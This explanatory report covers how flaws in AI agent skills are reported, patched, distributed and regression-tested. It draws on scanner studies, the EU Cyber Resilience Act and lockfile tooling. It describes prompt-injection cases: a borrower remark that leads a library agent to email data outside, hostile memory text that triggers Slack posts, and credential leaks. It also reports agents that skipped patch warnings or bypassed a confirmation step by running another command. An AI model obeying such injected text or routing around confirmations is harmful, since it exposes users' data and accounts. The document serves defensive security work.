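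The number of recorded fixes has since risen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) put the count at the end of November at 5,087 reported vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 (about 12%) confirmed as patched. Maintainers may have fixed some 400 flaws within a month, but it seems more likely that earlier fixes were added to the ledger late.

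Reports of flaws in skills could also build up into a backlog. ClawHub held 64,000 skills in May 2026, skills.sh 91,000, SkillsDirectory 36,000 and LobeHub 288,000, according to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026). Mecca and colleagues' scanner reported 289 possible flaws in 954 popular skills from skills.sh. At that rate, scanning all of skills.sh would produce about 27,600 reports. Checking them at half an hour each would take one person roughly eight years of full-time work. This is only a rough estimate, because less popular skills may have more flaws or fewer.

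Authors already receive warnings that they can do little about. Between them, the three audit services on skills.sh flagged 378 of the same 954 skills. Snyk, one of the three, flagged 326, 265 of them only under two broad rules, about reading outside content and relying on outside components that a scanner can't verify. The library skill's job is to read outside content, so it would probably still trigger a warning after its author removed the remarks step. An author who has learned to ignore such warnings may also ignore the tester's report.

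Under a sensible rule in Anthropic's policy, anyone who has found many flaws at once agrees on a pace with the maintainer before sending them. With skills, the finder could also group the reports by cause. For example, Li and colleagues found several skills whose confirmation step waits for typed input that an agent cannot give. A single report to the agent's maker might lead to a fix for all of them, while separate reports would leave each author to work around the same problem.

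### One report for several recipients

Proposals for better reporting of AI flaws mostly try to reduce duplicated work. In 2025, Longpre and other researchers called for standard report forms, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a centre to pass reports to every company concerned. *FLARE-AI*, which is unrelated to the testing tool FLARE, implements part of this proposal in software.

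On the form, the reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. These answers determine the later questions. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, while the existing systems have between 7 and 53. The reporter can download the completed report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The software does not keep a copy unless the reporter chooses to send one.

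This would suit the library flaw because the tester could use one form to notify the agent's maker, the model's maker and a coordinator, without first deciding who was responsible. The form also covers flaws that require no attacker, so Li and colleagues could report an unconfirmed deletion without calling it exploitable.

The reporting system designed by Longpre and colleagues would not solve the harder problem of reaching a skill's author. They designed it with large developers and established coordinators, and left for later work the question of how to handle flaws that spread through a chain of suppliers. They tested early versions by asking researchers to report flaws they had already found, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. Easier reporting could lengthen the queues, since the same report would arrive at several organisations and each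 might assume another was handling it. Naming one recipient as the coordinator would reduce that risk.

### What the law requires

All of these channels are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act creates legal duties for makers of software and connected devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other requirements from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

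The duty begins when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. The tester's 20 runs would not trigger it, nor would the flaws that Li and colleagues and Mecca and colleagues demonstrated in their own test environments.

The library skill's author probably has no duty even if a borrower exploits the flaw. The Act covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which generally excludes free, open-source software that earns its maker no money. A skill that a company publishes to help customers use its paid service is more likely to fall under the Act than a volunteer's. The Act also defines software as computer code. The library skill's script clearly qualifies, but the faulty step is an English sentence, and the Act does not mention agent skills. A regulator could reasonably treat the instructions and the script as one product, since neither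 does the job alone.

A registry is similar to a site that hosts open-source code. According to the Act's recitals, hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. The company that sells the agent software has the clearest duties, but only if the exploited weakness is in its product. People dispute whether the skill or the agent is at fault.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. If they find a vulnerability in a component built into their product, they must tell whoever maintains it. A company that ships the library skill with its agent would then have to report the remarks step to the skill's author. If the librarian installs the skill herself from a registry, it is much less likely to count as a component of the company's product, and there may be no legal duty for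 anyone to tell the author about the flaw.

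## Repairing a skill and testing the repair

If the library skill's author accepts the tester's report, the simplest repair is to delete the step that tells the agent to follow borrowers' remarks. But some borrowers want their letters sent to a relative, so the author might keep the step and add a warning to ignore suspicious requests. Either edit takes a few minutes, but finding out whether it works takes much longer, and users are protected only once they have the new version.

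### Patches written by a model

SkillSecurer, the tool built by Mecca and colleagues, finds flaws and proposes repairs. A language model reads the whole skill and supports each finding with a quotation, and the tool discards any finding whose quotation doesn't match the files. The tool then instructs the model to write a patch that changes as little as possible.

The researchers ran it on 954 popular skills from a 3 July 2026 snapshot of skills.sh. It flagged 168 (17.6%) and reported 289 findings. The most common kinds were unexpected code execution (96 findings), outside text that could redirect the agent (84), and misuse of identity or privileges (78). Some findings belong to more than one kind.

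Three reviewers then assessed the same 100 findings, drawn from 55 skills, and at least two of them confirmed 84. Confirmed flaws showed no marked link to a skill's popularity, language or publisher, although a sample of 55 skills could only reveal a strong one. In a separate check of 130 skills labelled normal in a benchmark, the tool flagged 45 and reviewers confirmed 74 of the 87 findings, so skills that pass as harmless can evidently still contain flaws.

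SkillSecurer produced a complete patch for 75 of the 84 confirmed flaws, and reviewers judged 65 of these patches effective, which is 87% of the patches and 77% of the flaws. Eight of the nine flaws without a complete patch were in two skills 17 to 19 times as long as the median skill. The ten ineffective patches typically left part of the risk in place, relied on instructions that nothing enforces, or restricted the skill too much. This review did not establish whether the 65 effective patches left the skills working properly.

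### Live tests before and after patching

Mecca and colleagues also attacked five of the flagged skills before and after patching them. They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in a container that gave it only the tools and permissions each skill needed. An attack counted only if it left a verifiable side effect. They tried each attack with six models:

| Flaw in the skill | Successful attacks before patching | Successful attacks after patching |
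|---|---|---|
| It gives unauthenticated access to a browser in which the user is logged in | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| It runs web content as commands | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| It runs code from a pull request | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| It puts text from a request into a command without making it safe | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| It sends a login credential to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 13 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

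Ten attacks stopped working after the patches, and none started working. If the patches had made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, the chance of all ten going the same way would be about 1 in 500. The patches almost certainly helped overall, but the evidence for each patch is much weaker because the study reports only one result per model. Two attacks on the pull-request skill stopped working after its patch, which could have been luck. The test can't show whether the fourth skill's patch helped, because no attack on that skill had worked before the patch.

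The remaining attack on the browser skill succeeded because DeepSeek V4 Flash did not follow the patch, which told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement. The model instead ran the skill's dependency-check script immediately. Mecca and colleagues call the patch correct and attribute the failure to the model. That is a fair judgement of the patch's wording, but the user would still have been exposed.

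The other two successes involved the credential skill. Its patch prohibited sending the credential, but put this prohibition in a troubleshooting section. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro loaded the skill and went straight to its publishing script without mentioning the prohibition. They may have had the text in memory, but the steps they followed never led to that section. Li and colleagues had found the same defect, a warning placed far from the instruction it concerns, among SEFZ's violations. A better patch would have changed the publishing step.

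A warning may also be redundant, since some models had described the hostile text as risky and still carried out the attack. Recognising the risk led consistently to safe behaviour only on the skill that put request text into a command. Repairs that remove the dangerous step therefore seem more promising than warnings.

Mecca and colleagues don't report whether the five patched skills could still do their normal work. This matters because a patch that broke a skill completely would also stop every attack. One version of the paper withholds the exact patches while the researchers finish disclosing the flaws, so its readers can't check this.

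### What each repair guarantees

When a maintainer adds the missing size check to the image program, the file that caused the crash will fail every time against anyone who has installed the update, though attackers may find another way to trigger the bug. An instruction is less reliable, because its effect on the model depends on the rest of the conversation and may vary between runs. Even if a warning reduced the library leak from 30% of runs to 1%, an attacker who kept submitting remarks would probably succeed eventually.

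The library flaw could be repaired in several places:

| Repair | What it guarantees | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Script*: remove the remarks before passing the loans to the agent | The script's output contains no remarks | The agent may open the spreadsheet directly |
| *Instructions*: delete the faulty step | The skill no longer tells the agent to obey borrowers | The model may obey a remark anyway |
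| *Instructions*: add a warning | Nothing, though it may make an attack less likely to succeed | The model may overlook or ignore the warning |
| *Permissions*: have the agent software block email until the librarian approves it | No email leaves through that tool without her approval | She may approve a harmful email, or the agent may do harm in another way |
| *Model*: train it to resist instructions in outside text | Nothing, though it may reduce the risk in every skill | A new attack may work, or the user may choose another model |

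The script repair comes closest to a normal software patch, but only if the agent has no other way to read the remarks. The smart-home agent similarly bypassed its skill's confirmation step by using a different command.

A permission can protect the librarian even when the model tries to follow the hostile instruction, because ordinary software enforces the permission. However, the skill's author usually can't change the librarian's permissions, and stricter ones can be inconvenient. For example, if the librarian requires approval for commands, the agent may interrupt her during tasks unrelated to the library skill. The author should therefore delete the faulty step even if the librarian restricts email, since other users may have looser settings.

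### Choosing a repair

*Scan Before You Install* offers the broadest test of different repairs. It covers 55 findings, 53 in individual skills and two in combinations of skills. For flaws in code, its tool first looks for another skill that does the same job, and suggests patching the code only if it finds no suitable replacement or the user declines it. For unsafe instructions, it edits the text and may also recommend a change to the agent's settings:

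| Repair chosen | Findings |
|---|---|
| Replace the skill | 13 |
| Replace the skill and change settings | 1 |
| Patch the code | 4 |
| Edit the instructions | 17 |
| Edit the instructions and change settings | 20 |

In more than half the cases where the tool edited instructions, it also recommended different settings. The researchers applied each repair they could test, repeated the original attack three times, and checked whether the skill could still complete its normal task. They classed 47 repairs as effective and six as partial. They could not test the other two because the sandbox prevented the replacement skills from installing what they needed.

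The researchers played the user and refused whenever the harmful action needed approval. The figure of 47 successes therefore assumes a user who recognises and refuses harmful requests. The researchers also count a patch as partial if it only tells the agent to ask for confirmation, because hostile text may lead the agent to skip that step. By this standard, the browser skill's patch would have been partial even if all six models had obeyed it.

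Three repetitions alone would be weak evidence that a repair worked. One attack on a combination of skills had worked in only 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex before any repair. At that rate, the attack would fail three times in a row 58% of the time even without a repair. The researchers therefore also required evidence that the repair had taken effect. For a permission, this could be a record that the agent's software had blocked the action. It is harder to show that an edited sentence caused a model to refuse, because the model might have refused anyway. The researchers reported outcomes for all the repairs together, so their results don't show whether edited instructions worked less often than changed settings.

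That combination consisted of a skill that searches old conversations and a skill that posts messages to Slack. Hostile text saved in an old conversation could lead the agent to send an unauthorised message. The tool considered eight replacements for the Slack skill:

- One was incompatible with the agents in the test.
- Three had no check before sending.
- One offered an optional review of drafts.
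- Two relied on an instruction to ask for confirmation.
- One used a separate messaging tool with its own approval setting.

The tool recommended the last one. With that replacement, users can keep letting the agent run ordinary commands without approval but still have to approve each Slack message.

### Getting the repair to users

Publishing a repaired skill is often easy. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), a skill's "version" is usually whatever its main repository contains at the moment of download, so new users get a repair as soon as the author saves it there. Many agents also update installed skills automatically when they next start. This delivers repairs quickly, but it could deliver a harmful change just as quickly. The updater usually doesn't ask the user for permission again, even if the new version needs access to another password or key.

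Automatic updates don't help users whose copy is no longer connected to the original. In *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills on GitHub, 50.5% of the files were exact copies of another file in the collection. People also make forks, which are copies of a repository that they can change independently. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) explains that people who make forks may or may not send their changes back to the original project. Someone who has rewritten the library skill for another library would probably have to add the repair by hand.

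*Skill Constellations* (2026) suggests that many copied skills never receive later changes to their source. Only 20.9% of copied skills followed a later edit, whereas copied code files adopt between 47% and 84% of security fixes. This comparison is somewhat unfair to skills, because their figure covers all kinds of edits, and users have less reason to adopt a change in wording than a security fix. But the study also found that the repositories holding the same version of a skill all updated to the same new version together in only 11.1% of changes. The odds were 3.3 times higher when one owner controlled all the copies.

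A registry could search for exact copies of a vulnerable skill and notify their owners. It would need a broader search to find edited copies, and someone would have to check whether those still contained the flaw.

Removing the skill from the registry doesn't remove installed copies, and it can cause other problems. *skills registry threat models* reports that some registries hide all of a banned publisher's skills, including those with no known problem. If a registry later lets someone else claim a deleted skill's name, that person could publish a harmful skill under it, and users whose software identifies skills only by name and version could install it. For a carelessly written skill, it would be better to mark the vulnerable version, stop new installations of it, and tell existing users about the repair.

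Skill authors may not prioritize security when they revise their skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that many edits refine instructions or make them more complete, while work on verification, error recovery and security remains underdeveloped.

### Pinned versions and lockfiles

The author and the librarian can discuss a repair more easily if they know exactly which version of the skill she has. Package managers, programs that install and update software components, often record the version in a lockfile. A good lockfile also stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, so the package manager can detect any change to them. Pinning a skill means keeping it at one version until the user decides to update.

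Several package managers now offer lockfiles for skills:

- Tank's *Lockfile (skills.lock)* documentation describes exact versions and hashes.
- skiletto (2026), whose version 0.3.0 appeared in July, records exact source versions and hashes.
- gskill (2026), also from July, can list outdated skills and update them.
- Astro's *lockfile* documentation describes a file that marks each skill as either pinned or automatically updated.

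Other developers distribute skills with the software that the skills describe. In September, Dart's *Skills CLI 1.0* introduced a tool for including skills in packages written in the Dart programming language. Gooding (2026), in *vlt 1.5.0 Adds Agent Skills Management*, describes a similar JavaScript feature, released in October, that records each skill's version in the project's lockfile. This could help keep a skill up to date with its software, but the package's maintainer would still have to publish a repair and users would have to install it.

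It is unclear how many people use the dedicated skill managers. One of them, ski, had a single star on GitHub, which suggests very little use. Socket's *skills* page listed 765,000 weekly downloads for the skills.sh installer, which takes skills directly from GitHub repositories, but automated systems may account for many of those downloads.

Pinning protects against unexpected changes but also delays repairs. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends installing a specific version, never simply the latest. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Workloft, 2026) describes a small firm that also waits 14 days before accepting a change to any of its 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages. The wait gives other people time to notice a malicious update, but it would also leave a known flaw in place for two weeks unless someone overrode the rule and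 gave a written reason.

A lockfile records that the librarian has version 1.4, but not whether that version is vulnerable. To find that out, her package manager would need to check a database of known flaws. NVIDIA's *scanning agent skills* guide describes checking the software components a skill uses against the public database OSV.dev. A flaw in the skill's own instructions would also need a public record before a tool could warn her this way.

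Before accepting an update, a librarian should be able to see what changed, as ski allows. This could work especially well for instructions, since she could notice that the author had removed the remarks step even if she can't read code.

### Keeping the attack as a regression test

A repaired flaw can return when someone edits the skill or merges in an old copy. Programmers guard against this with regression tests, which repeat a past failure after each change to check that it has not come back. For the image program, the test can be as simple as opening the file that used to crash it. For the library skill, the author would need to keep:

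- the old and repaired versions of the skill
- a test spreadsheet with invented borrowers and the hostile remark
- the agent's settings and the exact software and model versions
- a fake email service that records where each message goes
- a program that fails the test if an address reaches the outside account
- a normal task, such as drafting three reminders, that the skill must still complete

Testing the old version alongside the new one helps show whether the repair or the model stopped the leak. If neither version leaks anything, the model may have started resisting that particular remark, and the author would need another remark or another model to test the repair. For example, testing only on Claude Sonnet 5 could not have shown whether Mecca and colleagues' patches worked, because that model had resisted every attack before patching.

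Running both versions 20 times on each of three models would take two hours at a minute per run. Twenty clean runs with one model would show, with 95% confidence, only that the leak rate with that model is below about 14%. A short test like this can catch a serious regression after an edit, but it can't replace a longer one like the registry's 300 runs.

The author should run the test whenever the skill, the model, the agent software or the permissions change. A change of model won't appear in the skill's edit history, so the author should also run the test on a schedule. Changes in other software can also make a skill outdated, and *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that this can happen without any error message. For example, if the library's email program removed its command for saving drafts, the agent might look for another way to finish the task and send the letters instead.

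The author should keep several differently worded remarks meant to produce the same result, because a repair might block only the wording in the original report. A colleague could withhold some until the repair is finished, so that the author can't tailor the new instructions to the test. The remarks should stay private, since a public test file would give attackers working examples.

Some checks don't need a model. A simple program can confirm that the deleted remarks step hasn't returned or that a script no longer contains a key. These checks are quick and produce the same result every time, so the author can run them after every edit and save the longer agent tests for changes that could affect behaviour.
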